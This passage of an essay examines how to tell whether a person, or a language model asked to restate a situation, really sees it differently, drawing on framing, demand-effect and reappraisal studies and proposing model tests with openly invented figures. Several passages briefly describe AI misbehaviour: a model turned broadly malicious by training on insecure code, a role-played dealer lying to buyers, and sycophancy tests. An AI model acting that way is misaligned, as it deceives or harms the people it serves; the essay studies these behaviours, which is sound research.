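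A defender of construals could reply that choosing the starting point is itself a way of seeing the outcome, and for some people it may be. But the participants in the experiment answered right after reading a sentence that supplied the starting point, so we can't tell from their choices whether it affected anything else they thought or felt. Some may even have understood the facts differently, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

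A better test would look at feelings that the choice rule does not predict. The experimenter could tell both groups that the sure programme had gone ahead, with 200 people saved and 400 dead, and then ask them to write to the health minister. If the people who had read about lives saved mostly thanked the minister, and the others mostly wrote about the dead, the wording would have affected more than their choice of programme, and the choice rule would not explain the difference.

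José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some framing effects are rational. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail for Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his ships and his people, but would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon's preferences can still be rational, because each description brings out something about the act that matters, and Agamemnon would overlook a reason if he considered only one.

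This does not justify the answers to the disease problem. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind, whereas each person in the experiment saw only one. He also has two conflicting concerns, while the participants had the same concern under either description, to keep people alive. But his case suggests that a change of wording is most likely to change how someone construes a situation when the two descriptions engage different concerns. As a father he dreads the sacrifice, and as a commander he feels bound to make it. These feelings differ in kind, not just in strength, so a curve that assigns values to numbers of lives could not account for them.

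### Exhaustion and bribes

Suppose the colleague notices on Wednesday that the employee no longer avoids her supervisor and doesn't seem to mind his emails. The employee may still see as much contempt in the three words as before, but have flu and be too tired to take the long way to the kitchen to avoid him.

Depression can have a similar effect for months. A depressed man may see his sister's visit as a kindness and an unpaid bill as a threat, but still stay in bed. Goldie, in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, holds that emotional feelings involve a special way of thinking of their object, so if the man has lost the feeling, he has also lost that way of thinking of the visit. On Roberts's theory, he may still construe the visit as kind but have lost the concern that made him glad of it. Roberts's theory makes better sense of a man who says, "I can see how kind she's being, and it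 does nothing for me."

The colleague can guard against this mistake by looking at how the employee reacts to other things. If she is as indifferent to her brother's wedding as to the supervisor's emails, her indifference is no evidence that she sees the emails differently. If she is excited about the wedding and furious with the accounts department, but calm about the emails, exhaustion probably doesn't explain her calm.

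Conduct can also change while the construal stays the same. Suppose the director offers the employee £1,000 to work amicably with her supervisor until Christmas. She greets him every morning, laughs at his jokes and answers his emails within minutes, though they still look contemptuous to her. The money gives her a reason to be friendly but does not remove her reason for wanting to keep away. M behaved just as well towards D while despising her, without being paid to. The colleague would learn more about how the employee sees her supervisor from where she chooses to sit at lunch in January, after she has received the money.

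Bribing someone into a feeling is harder, because people can't stop being hurt just by deciding to. But £1,000 might cheer the employee up enough that for a while nothing hurts. One way round this is to look for several feelings that belong together. The philosopher Bennett Helm, whose theory Lacewing also reviews, holds that a concern commits a person to a pattern of emotions. A parent who cares about a child's well-being should feel fear when something threatens it, anger at anyone responsible, and joy when the child does well. If the employee now sees the three words as coming from a man in a rush, she should be embarrassed at having told half the office that he despised her, and feel some sympathy when she hears that he missed his train. The £1,000 might ease her hurt, but it would not make her embarrassed.

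## Reports that follow instructions

The employee's embarrassment would be good evidence because her colleague never suggested it. Most experiments on reappraisal have relied on weaker evidence. An experimenter tells people to reinterpret a picture so that it upsets them less, then asks how upsetting they find it. People who give a lower rating may see the picture differently, or they may just be giving the answer they know the experimenter wants.

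A demand effect occurs when people's answers change because of what they think the experimenter wants. In *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush trace the idea to Martin Orne, who in 1962 drew attention to "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include the procedure, campus rumours and the experimenter's manner. Orne thought that most participants want to be good subjects and help the study succeed. If they take a test twice with some treatment in between, even the slowest will realise that the second result is supposed to differ.

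In many experiments, participants have to guess the hypothesis, but an instruction to see something differently reveals it. "Reinterpret this picture so that you feel less negative" includes both the treatment and the expected result. The colleague gave the employee a similar hint when he offered her the word "haste".

### The weight of a backpack

Earlier studies had reported that slopes look steeper and distances longer to people wearing a heavy backpack. In *Who Is Being Deceived* (2009), Durgin, Baird and colleagues tested whether the weight or the social situation was responsible. Some participants judged a slope while wearing a heavy backpack, with no cover story. Others wore the same kind of backpack but heard an elaborate cover story that it held equipment for recording their muscle activity. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about what they thought the backpack was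 for.

The highest estimates came from people who were not given the cover story, guessed that the backpack was meant to affect their judgment, and thought that it had. People who wore the backpack but believed the cover story gave the same estimates as people with no backpack. Durgin and colleagues concluded that the backpack had biased people's judgments without changing how steep the slope looked.

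The hypothesis is easy to guess. *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort* describes a questionnaire in which 14 students read about an experiment where people judge distances while wearing a backpack. Nine correctly predicted the direction of the effect, and the other five expected an effect but didn't give a direction. In experiments in *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment*, effort did not affect the distance estimates of people who were given a cover story.

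A questionnaire after the experiment is an imperfect way to find out who guessed the hypothesis. Corneille and Lush mention a study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted to knowing it when interviewers asked later. Detailed questions can instead lead people to claim they guessed it when they had not. The backpack study is less vulnerable to this problem than most because the cover story changed the estimates themselves.

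### When demand changes the experience

People who respond to demand may really have the experiences they report. Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways of going along with a hypothesis. A participant can fake the answer. She can deliberately imagine what the experimenter wants her to experience, and so really experience it, as readers grieve for characters they know are invented. Or she can bring about the experience without realising it. Corneille and Lush call this third way phenomenological control and compare it to responding to a hypnotist's suggestions. In one experiment they cite, people had to decide whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It never did, but in later interviews about 30% of the participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it.

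The employee could respond to her colleague in any of these ways. She might say "He was in a hurry" to end the conversation. She might try to picture a rushed man and briefly succeed. Or the message might come to look hasty to her because her colleague clearly wanted it to, though she would sincerely say she had simply noticed its haste. In this last case, demand would have produced a new construal. So even if the colleague knew that his request had changed her description, he would not know whether it had also changed her construal.

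This also limits what the backpack study shows. It gives good reason to think the weight alone did not raise the estimates, but the slope may still have looked steeper to some of the people who expected it to.

### Inferring what people see from their eyes

Researchers who study conscious perception have tried to avoid the problem with no-report methods, which infer what a person sees from some other response, often an eye movement, instead of asking. Many use binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the person usually sees only one at a time, with the two alternating. As with the duck-rabbit, what the person sees changes while the images stay the same.

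If the images move, a person's eye movements show which one they are seeing. When a pattern drifts across someone's view, like fields passing a train window, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back. In an experiment in *Perceptual Rivalry*, eight observers had stripes moving left in front of one eye and stripes moving right in front of the other. During the slow movements, their eyes drifted left at about 1.1 degrees per second when they saw the leftward stripes, and right at about the same speed when they saw the rightward ones.

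Researchers first check such a measure against reports. In *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability*, the switches inferred from 24 observers' eye movements closely matched the ones they reported by hand, in both frequency and timing. Researchers can then stop asking for reports of the switches, or ask observers to report something else. In part of the experiment in *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception*, people only had to keep their eyes on the centre of an ambiguous moving pattern, and nobody told them that their eyes would reveal how they saw it. In *The pupil response to perceptual switches* (Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp, 2025), observers watched a rotating sphere made of triangles and reported when the triangles turned upside down, while the researchers inferred from the observers' eye movements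 when the sphere seemed to change direction.

The method still depends on reports at the start, as Wittgenstein's physiologist did. But demand is less of a worry there, because the experimenter has no preference about which stripes someone sees at a given moment. A greater worry is that the match may not hold for other images. According to *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, when one eye receives stripes moving horizontally and the other receives stripes moving vertically, the eyes move in a direction between the two, but the person sees only one or the other. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, add that people with nothing to report may start to daydream, so a difference between reporting and not reporting may partly reflect boredom.

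No known eye movement distinguishes seeing contempt from seeing haste. To apply the method to the employee, researchers would need a response that differs between the two and that she has no reason to control. Many researchers studying reappraisal hoped that a brain response to emotional pictures would serve this purpose.

### Ratings went one way and the brain response another

The late positive potential is a change in voltage that electrodes pick up over the top and back of the head, starting about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. It is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. Many experiments have found that it shrinks when people reappraise an unpleasant picture, and researchers have taken this as evidence that reappraisal really reduces the picture's effect on people. But the mental load of reappraising could also shrink the potential.

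In the preprint *Emotion regulation or dual task*, Sambuco, Versace and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by asking people to strengthen their feelings as well as weaken them. If the brain response follows feeling, it should grow when people try to feel more and shrink when they try to feel less. If it reflects mental load, it should shrink in both cases.

Their 107 participants were daily smokers from Houston who had enrolled in a tobacco study. Each participant saw a picture for one second, then an instruction, and then the same picture for two seconds. "View" meant looking at the picture naturally. "Enhance" meant using reappraisal to strengthen the emotion, for example by imagining an outcome that would intensify it. "Suppress" meant using reappraisal to weaken it, for example by imagining that things would turn out well. Participants then rated the intensity of their emotion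 from 1 to 7.

The ratings changed in the direction of the instructions. Unpleasant pictures averaged 5.38 under "enhance", 5.10 under "view" and 4.79 under "suppress". For pleasant pictures, the averages were 4.95, 4.60 and 4.27, in the same order.

The researchers calculated two contrasts from the brain response between 400 and 800 milliseconds. The first, enhance minus suppress, measures whether the direction of the instruction mattered. The second, twice view minus enhance minus suppress, measures whether having either task lowered the response. The table illustrates both with invented values in microvolts.

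| What affects the response | View | Enhance | Suppress | Enhance − suppress | 2 × view − enhance − suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mental load only | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

An experiment with only "view" and "suppress" would show a fall from 5 to 4 in both of the first two rows, so it could not distinguish them. Direction and load could also both have an effect, as in the third row, so finding an effect of load would not rule out an effect of direction. The researchers therefore needed both contrasts.

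The results resembled the second row. Enhance minus suppress was −0.01. The load contrast was 0.89, so the two instructions lowered the response by about 0.45 microvolts on average. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For direction, the data were 9.3 times as probable if the instructions made no difference as if they did. For load, the factor in favour of no difference was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times as probable if there was a difference.

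Two further checks supported this. A classifier using all 129 sensors distinguished emotional from neutral pictures with 75% accuracy, but it distinguished "enhance" from "suppress" with only 55% accuracy, which was not reliably better than guessing. People whose ratings changed most with the instructions also did not show larger differences in their brain responses (r = .06).

The preprint's summary calls the evidence against an effect of direction strong, but a Bayes factor of 9.3 is only moderate on the scale the researchers adopted. For pleasant pictures, the fall under "suppress" was not significant when tested separately. Still, there is no sign that trying to feel more increased the brain response, as it should have if the response followed feeling.

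The result also has a precedent in research on pain. In *The dynamics of pain reappraisal*, Adamczyk, Ligeza and Wyczesany (2020) gave 29 women electric shocks on the forearm. They asked the women to imagine sometimes that the shocks came from a dangerous uninsulated cable, and sometimes that they were a healing electrotherapy. An experiment is unlikely to get much closer to rival construals of one sensation. Yet both instructions reduced activity in pain-related brain areas by a similar amount, compared with experiencing the shocks naturally. The researchers suggest that mental load could explain this, though they think that a change of meaning contributed too.

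### Attention or feeling

Someone who trusts the ratings can reply that the late positive potential measures attention, not feeling. Sambuco and colleagues largely accept this, since they treat the potential as a sign of how much processing people devote to a picture. It is larger for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, so if a viewer came to see a grim hospital scene as the start of a recovery, their feelings could change from dread to hope while the response stayed the same.

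If the reply is right, the smaller brain response no longer confirms the lower ratings, and the experiment removes one reason to believe that reappraisal changes feelings. It does not show that reappraisal leaves feelings unchanged, and the ratings may still be accurate. Sambuco and colleagues claim only that demand is a possible explanation of the ratings, which is all their data support.

They may also have stopped measuring too soon, as their analysis covered only the first second. Cao, Li and Niznikiewicz (2020), in *Neural characteristics of cognitive reappraisal success and failure*, recorded the response for five seconds in 26 people, who started to reappraise when the picture appeared. For about the first three seconds, reappraisal increased the response, whether or not people's ratings improved. After that, the response was larger only in the 13 people whose ratings had improved.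 This needs repeating, because the groups were small and the researchers chose the cut-off after looking at the recordings. They also cite earlier studies in which reappraisal lowered the response, raised it or had no effect, so it is hard to say how a successful reappraisal should change it.

Some evidence suggests that ratings are more than guesses at the desired answer. Sheppes, Brady and Samson (2014), in *In (visual) search for a new distraction*, compared reappraisal with hunting for small letters hidden in a picture. With very unpleasant pictures, people who hunted for letters felt less negative than people who reappraised. The researchers then gave the same instructions to 41 other people, who only imagined following them while reading descriptions of pictures. This group expected hunting for letters in a very unpleasant picture to make them feel worse than simply looking at it. The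 people who did the task therefore can't just have been giving the ratings people would expect.

But people can know which result the experimenter wants without expecting it. Someone told to reappraise a picture to feel less negative knows what would please the experimenter, even if they doubt that reappraisal will work. The imagined ratings are evidence against the idea that people report whatever they expected to feel, but not against the idea that they adjust their answers to be helpful.

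### Differences between people and changes within a person

If ratings, brain responses and questionnaires all measured how well a person reappraises, the people who did best on one should tend to do best on the others. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, tested this by combining 40 brain-imaging datasets from 2,175 participants. They compared how much a person's ratings improved when they reappraised unpleasant pictures or other material, how much their amygdala response fell, and how they described their use of reappraisal in a questionnaire.

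| Measures compared | Correlation across people | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ratings and change in the amygdala | 0.08 | 1,377 |
| Change in ratings and questionnaire | 0.05 | 1,397 |
| Change in the amygdala and questionnaire | 0.01 | 1,833 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and it is tiny. Squaring 0.08 gives 0.0064, so the improvement in people's ratings would account for less than 1% of the variation in how much their amygdala response fell. A study would need 1,105 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small.

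Most of the questionnaires asked how often people reappraise, and people who do something often may not be good at it. Three of the studies, with 444 participants, also asked how good people thought they were at it. These answers were not significantly related to the change in ratings. They were significantly related to the change in amygdala activity, but people who thought they were better at reappraising had slightly smaller reductions, not larger ones.

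A correlation across people can be zero even when reappraisal changes both measures in everyone, so the lack of a correlation does not show that reappraisal fails. Suppose that when two women reappraise, one woman's ratings fall by two points and her amygdala response by one unit, while the other's ratings fall by one point and her amygdala response by two units. Both measures fell in both women, but the woman with the larger fall in ratings had the smaller fall in amygdala response. To learn whether feelings and brain responses change together within a person, researchers have to compare that person's measurements across different occasions.

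The match between ratings and brain activity is much better in research cited by Sicorello and colleagues, in which patterns of activity across the brain predict how a person's ratings vary from one picture to the next. They also explain why comparisons between people are so uninformative. In two large samples, only 7 to 8% of the variation in ratings of unpleasant pictures came from differences between people, and the rest came from differences among each person's own ratings. Differences between people accounted for about 60% of the variation in amygdala responses. Much of that 60% may have little to do with emotion, because people with strong amygdala responses tend to have strong responses all over the brain, perhaps partly because of differences in their blood vessels.

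One of their findings does concern changes within a person. In the four largest studies, with 730 participants, unpleasant pictures increased the amygdala's response, but reappraising them did not reduce it on average. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that reappraisal may change the quality of an emotion without making the picture less salient. The message might likewise stop hurting the employee but still catch her eye whenever she opens her inbox.

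### Whether the marks agree

Experiments would have to show whether the four marks (persistence, salience, unprompted inference and feeling) always change together, because the definition of a construal can't settle that. If they do, the colleague can check whichever is easiest. But if they turned out to be unrelated, it would be hard to treat them as effects of one representation or as one cluster of dispositions, and "She sees it as haste" would be a loose name for several separate changes.

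The existing evidence doesn't settle this. Ratings and the late positive potential diverged, but the late positive potential is at best an indirect measure of attention. The correlations across people concern who is good at reappraising, not whether one person's marks change together. Neither Sambuco and colleagues nor Sicorello and colleagues tested what people inferred from a reinterpretation or whether the reinterpretation lasted.

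A better test would follow the same people through many situations. For each one, the experimenter would suggest a new description and later record which details the person recalls first, what she expects to happen next and whom she wants to avoid. Some suggestions would change how she sees the situation and others would not. If these three marks changed in the same situations, they would form a cluster, even if she changed less overall than other participants.

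The test would also need measures that the instruction does not name. After "Try to feel less upset", the worst question to ask is how upset someone feels. After "He was in a hurry", the experimenter might ask the employee which of several projects she would like to join, including one led by her supervisor. She could still guess the purpose. To find out how likely that is, the experimenter can describe the study to other people and ask them to predict the result, as the backpack researchers did. If most of them can't predict which projects she will favour after hearing that he was in a hurry, she probably wasn't choosing a project to please anyone.

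If participants can predict the result, the experimenter could use a control from Orne's research on hypnosis. Orne asked some people to act hypnotised, and experimenters could not tell them from people who were. Here, one group would reinterpret the message and another would act as if they had. If both groups gave the same results on a measure, people could produce those results without seeing the message differently.

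## What happens when a language model restates a situation

A user can give a language model the supervisor's reply and ask it to describe the reply as hasty. The model will almost certainly do so, but its answer, like the employee's, does little to prove that it sees the reply differently. However, an experimenter can trace the steps from the request to the model's answer and rerun the conversation from any point, which the colleague could not do with the employee.

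### From the request to the next word

Suppose the context contains the six facts about the supervisor's reply, from its length to the two meetings, followed by the request "Describe his reply as haste." *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes the probability of a possible next word as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are all the words so far.

The request works by changing the probabilities of the model's next words. In an invented example, the model might continue "His reply was" with "dismissive" 30% of the time and "rushed" 5% of the time without the request, and 1% and 60% of the time with it. Once the system has drawn "rushed", that word becomes part of the context, and the words after it are likely to fit it. The model is then more likely to mention the two meetings than the missing thanks, although the request mentioned neither.

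The user then asks how the employee should open tomorrow's meeting with her supervisor. The model computes its advice from the facts, the request, the restatement and the new question. Both the restatement and the user's request for it favour haste as the explanation, and either could make the advice friendlier. If the request makes it friendlier, the model is still following an instruction, which is much like a demand effect.

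### Three possible results

A restatement could affect what the model does later in any of three ways:

- Only the requested sentence changes. The model writes "He was in a hurry" and then gives the employee the same advice as it would have given anyway.
- Later output changes because the sentence is still in the context. The advice becomes friendlier, but it would change back if someone removed the sentence.
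- The model handles the situation differently even without the sentence.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how text in the context can affect what a model writes. A user asked for code to analyse data with one method, and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new code, but wrote correct code when the researchers removed its earlier reply.

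Asking a language model to restate a situation cannot change the model in a way that lasts once the text is gone. A model with the same parameters and context computes the same probabilities, so deleting every trace of the restatement leaves the model exactly as if nobody had asked for it. Fine-tuning can produce a lasting change because it alters the parameters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that some kinds of training shift a model's internal representation of truth, while prompting hardly does.

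Text other than the restatement can also carry the change. Suppose the model plans the employee's week while "He was in a hurry" is in the context, and the plan leaves Thursday free for the supervisor's comments. If someone then deletes the restatement, the plan remains, and later advice will probably fit it. Huang and colleagues point out that some products summarise the early part of a long conversation or save notes in separate files. In ordinary use, then, a user may lose the restatement without noticing and keep its consequences. A one-sentence summary may instead keep "he was in a hurry" and lose any evidence against it.

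### Translating the four marks

An experimenter can't observe how a model behaves the next morning or whether it avoids someone in a corridor, so each mark of seeing a situation differently needs a counterpart that the experimenter can measure.

The employee's construal persisted if she still saw haste when she came across the message again. To test persistence in a model, an experimenter can remove the restatement from the context and then set a new task about the same message. Another way is to challenge the model. Sturgeon and colleagues insert a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and record how often the model stands by the claim.

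A model's response to a challenge is hard to interpret, as the employee's was. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models answered a question twice, with the first answer either visible the second time or replaced by "xx". The models changed their answers less often when the first was visible, so a restatement may survive a challenge just because the model can still see it. A model may also drop a restatement just because the user sounds doubtful. The experimenter can check for this by comparing how the model responds to doubt and to evidence. If the model gives up "haste" when the user asks "Are you sure?" but keeps it when told that the supervisor spent the afternoon playing golf, it is responding to the user's tone more than to the situation.

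To test salience, the experimenter can ask for an unguided summary, such as two sentences on what happened for someone who wasn't there, and count how often each of the six facts appears. If the restatement has changed what is salient, the meetings should appear more often and the missing thanks less often. Engineers use "attention" in a different sense, for a mechanism inside most language models. Attention weights are numbers that set how much the computation at one word draws on each earlier word. A model has many sets of these weights, and a word can have a large weight for grammatical reasons, so a large weight on "Fine" would not show that its curtness mattered to the answer.

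A summary mostly measures prominence. To measure centrality, the experimenter can apply Camp's rough test by running the conversation again with one fact changed. If the model explains the reply completely differently when both meetings are cancelled, the meetings were central to its explanation.

To test for unprompted inference, the experimenter needs a task that does not mention the restatement. Sturgeon and colleagues use questions whose answers depend on the claim they are testing. One of their claims, for a model playing Charles Darwin, is that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A suitable question might be whether light could cross a space with nothing at all in it. For the supervisor's message, the experimenter could ask the model to plan the employee's week and check whether the plan leaves time for revisions. Association is an even greater worry with models than with people,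 because models learn by predicting which words follow which. Distant implications, such as whether the plan includes preparing for the director's questions, are therefore better tests.

Feeling has no obvious counterpart in a language model, since a model can write "I feel relieved" on request as easily as "He was in a hurry." Motivation does have one, a choice between actions with stated drawbacks. The experimenter could ask the model to decide whether the employee should request a transfer to another team, which would get her away from the supervisor but lose her a £1,000 bonus. If she had nothing to lose, the model might recommend a transfer just to be safe. The choice shows how heavily the supervisor's contempt counts in the model's decisions, but since the employee would lose the bonus and not the model, it doesn't show whether the model has anything like a concern of its own.

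*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) uses a similar list to define "emotional organisation" as internal states that represent how good or bad something is and that affect attention, inference, memory, action or communication. The definition does not require feeling. Zare adds that an internal state can affect a model's output without the coordinated effects typical of an emotion, which is a reason to measure several marks in the same conversation.

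### A test with five conditions

The test uses five versions of one conversation. Each begins with the six facts and ends with the same three tasks. The model summarises what happened, estimates the chance that the supervisor will send comments by Friday, and decides whether the employee should ask for the transfer. The versions differ in what comes between the facts and the tasks:

- **No restatement:** nothing comes between them.
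- **Benign:** the user asks the model to describe the reply as haste, and it does.
- **Hostile:** the user asks the model to describe the reply as contempt, and it does.
- **Benign, deleted:** the experimenter removes both the request for haste and the answer before the tasks.
- **Benign, quoted:** the user asks the model to write down a colleague's view that the reply was hasty, and it does.

All the figures below are invented. They imagine 200 runs of each version.

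| Version | Summaries that mention the missing thanks | Average estimated chance of comments | Runs that choose the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restatement | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Benign | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| Hostile | 82% | 12% | 60% |
| Benign, deleted | 61% | 30% | 39% |
| Benign, quoted | 52% | 37% | 31% |

The benign and hostile restatements have opposite effects on the model's choice. It chooses the transfer 60% of the time after the hostile restatement, 20% after the benign one, and 40% with no restatement. The choice therefore depends on the restatement's content rather than on the act of writing one. The reasoning is the same as with the direction and load contrasts in the reappraisal experiment. If all five rows were alike, the restatement would have changed only the sentence the model was asked to write. If both restatements had made the model mention the thanks less often,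 it might simply have been avoiding repetition.

If only the summaries had changed, the restatement might have affected little beyond the model's wording. A change in all three measures would be better evidence that the restatement affected how the model handled the situation.

The results for the deleted version and the version with no restatement differ by no more than one point. With 200 runs each, the standard error of a difference between two percentages near 40% is about five points, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. For a model with fixed parameters, the two versions have to match if the deletion is complete. A real difference would mean that the experimenter had missed something, such as a summary of the deleted exchange or activations that the system had stored while the sentence was still there.

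Deleting the restatement is more informative if the model does something else first. Suppose the model plans the employee's week after restating the situation, and the experimenter then deletes the restatement but leaves the plan. If the model still chose the transfer in only about 20% of runs, the plan would be causing the effect. The comparison runs without a restatement would need a plan too. Deletion would also be informative after fine-tuning on charitable restatements, since any remaining change would have to come from the new parameters.

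The quoted version tests whether it matters whose view the sentence expresses. If quoting haste had as much effect as asserting it, the effect would come from the words themselves, and any mention of haste might produce it. If quoting it had no effect, the model's own assertion would matter. In the invented result, quoting has about half the effect of asserting, which could mean that both matter. But someone's opinion is weaker evidence than a plain statement, so a careful reader might discount it in the same way.

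Kumaran and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, with 36 conditions. They hid or showed the model's first answer, and also gave it an answer from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or was replaced by "xx". Because they had invented the second model, they could give it any accuracy they liked. In a further experiment, they replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, still presented as its own, to find out whether the model was merely copying. The five-condition test could borrow this method. The experimenter would write "He was in a hurry" and put it on the model's side of the conversation, with no request before it. If this had the full effect, the model wouldn't need to be asked for the sentence or to produce it itself.

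The experimenter should also vary the wording. Zare discusses Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed standard for attributing representations to models, which says that a representation should stay the same when a statement is rephrased without changing its meaning. "He was pressed for time" should therefore have about the same effect as "He was in a hurry." The test also needs many other situations, because 200 runs of one conversation are evidence about only one message.

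### Whether text in the context counts

Suppose a real test gave the results in the table. The benign restatement changes the summary, the estimate and the choice, and all three changes disappear when the experimenter deletes the restatement. It is debatable whether the model construes the reply as haste while the restatement is there.

One side says that the sentence is only a cue, like the poster by the office lift, because anyone could paste it into another model's context and probably get a similar effect. The employee's construal, by contrast, isn't written down where her colleague could cross it out.

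The other side says that the context is the model's working memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) supports part of this view. It treats the text that models write while working through a problem as a state in the computing sense, which holds what a process needs to continue. Changing the state changes what happens next. On this view, deleting the sentence is more like making the employee forget Monday afternoon than like taking down a poster. She would lose her new construal too, but that wouldn't show that she had never had it.

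The comparison with working memory does not show that a model sees a situation differently when it restates it. A person can keep a phone number in mind without seeing anything in terms of it. Also, the text discussed in *State over Tokens* is part of solving a problem, whereas the model wrote "He was in a hurry" because a user asked. *State over Tokens* also warns that such text may function differently from what it seems to mean. For instance, a sentence about haste might make the model's replies kinder in general without making it treat the supervisor as a man short of time.

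But calling the sentence a cue doesn't settle whether the model has a construal either, because a cue can produce a construal that lasts only as long as the cue does. The children in Child's example really did see a rabbit when the picture was among other rabbits. The colleague's word "haste" might have produced a construal in the employee, but the word was not itself that construal. Similarly, if the model has a construal, it is something the sentence produces, not the sentence itself.

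On the dispositional account, the results in the table might be enough to count as a short-lived construal, which would belong to the model together with its context. On the representational account, researchers would also have to find a state in the activations that produced all three changes. A model with such a construal would still not have a charitable character. Zare argues that character requires enough continuity over time for separate episodes to add up to a history, and here the effect ends with the deletion.

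### Role-play and persona selection

Shanahan and colleagues think it best to describe a conversational model as playing a role, continuing the conversation as a suitable character would. They deny that it has a true voice behind its characters and call it "role-play all the way down". On this view, when the model restates the supervisor's reply, it is playing a helpful assistant who obliges the user. If the user asks whether it really sees haste, it answers as the same character.

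They add that the model does not settle on one character in advance. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to choose the object. It answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, but has not fixed on an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it will sometimes name a different one that fits equally well.

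This suggests testing the restatement by asking the model what had kept the supervisor so busy and generating the answer several times from the same point in the conversation. If the role-play reading is right, the answers might give different causes, such as a train, a budget meeting and a sick child, each consistent with the conversation. But this would not show that the model lacks a construal, because the employee could also see the supervisor as hurried without having any particular cause in mind.

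Asking in different conversations would be more informative. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer, who tells each buyer only lies that buyer can't detect. The model's answers may be consistent within one conversation, but comparing conversations exposes the dishonesty. The experimenter could likewise give the model the same six facts in one conversation with the employee and another with the director. If the model tells one that the reply was hasty and the other that it was contemptuous, its answer depends on the part it is playing for each listener.

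The paper focuses on base models, which are trained only to predict text, and leaves open how well the idea applies to models further trained as assistants. It also notes that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue, in which case regenerating only the final answer would not change the object.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They consider it sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute them to the model. The question about the employee then arises again for the Assistant, which might see haste or might only say "haste" because a user asked.

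Their account also implies that requested behaviour reveals less about the Assistant than unrequested behaviour. They compare a child who is praised for bullying and learns to bully with one who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act. They use this idea to explain why training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in general, but doesn't when the training prompts ask for insecure code.

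By the same reasoning, "He was in a hurry" suggests that the Assistant is charitable if the user didn't ask for a charitable restatement, but shows only that it follows instructions if the user did. Training on unrequested charitable restatements should therefore make the Assistant more charitable in other conversations, and training on requested ones should have a smaller effect. Something similar should happen within a single conversation, because *the persona selection model* also holds that earlier text affects which version of the Assistant the model simulates.

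An experimenter could test this by putting the same sentence on the model's side of two conversations, once after a request to describe the reply as haste and once after the question "What do you make of his reply?" In both, the experimenter then asks about a curt email from someone in accounts. Persona selection predicts a more charitable answer after the open question. If association were responsible, the answer should be at least as charitable after the request, because that conversation mentions haste twice.

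Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. The possibilities range from a model that has its own aims and only acts the part to a neutral simulation in which only the characters have aims. In the comments on *the persona selection model*, a critic objects that its supporters could have explained most of the evidence just as well if it had been the opposite, and asks for surprising predictions in advance. A co-author replies that the opposite results would not have supported the theory. To avoid the same dispute over the email from accounts, the experimenter should write down before the test how much more charitable the answer must be after the open question to support the theory, and what result would count against it.

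## What experiments on language models have found

Most of the experiments relevant to these proposals concern beliefs, personality traits or habits. Researchers have tested whether a model that calls itself agreeable acts agreeably, and whether a model playing Charles Darwin reasons as if light needed an aether to travel through. These studies did not test whether a model interprets a short email as contemptuous or hurried.

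A belief is not a construal, so evidence that a model has accepted a statement is not yet evidence that it sees the situation differently. Researchers can still use the same method to study construals, changing what a model says or reads and then measuring something that the change does not dictate. Negative results are more informative about construals than positive ones. If a new self-description affects only the answers that repeat it, there is no sign of a new construal. When the effects are much broader, the model may have a new construal, but it may instead have a new belief or just still be following an instruction.

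### Self-reports and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared what language models report about themselves with what they do. It tested 12 models trained to follow instructions, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in two questionnaires written for people. One measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other measures self-regulation, or how well someone controls their behaviour to reach a goal.

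The models then did tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** it pairs names typical of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** it answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. The researchers check whether the first rating fits its accuracy and whether the two ratings agree.
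- **Sycophancy:** it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion in front of it.

Each model did every task 27 times, with different standing instructions and different amounts of randomness. The researchers estimated how each trait related to each task and compared the direction of that relationship with findings on people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, so a model that reports more extraversion should turn over more cards.

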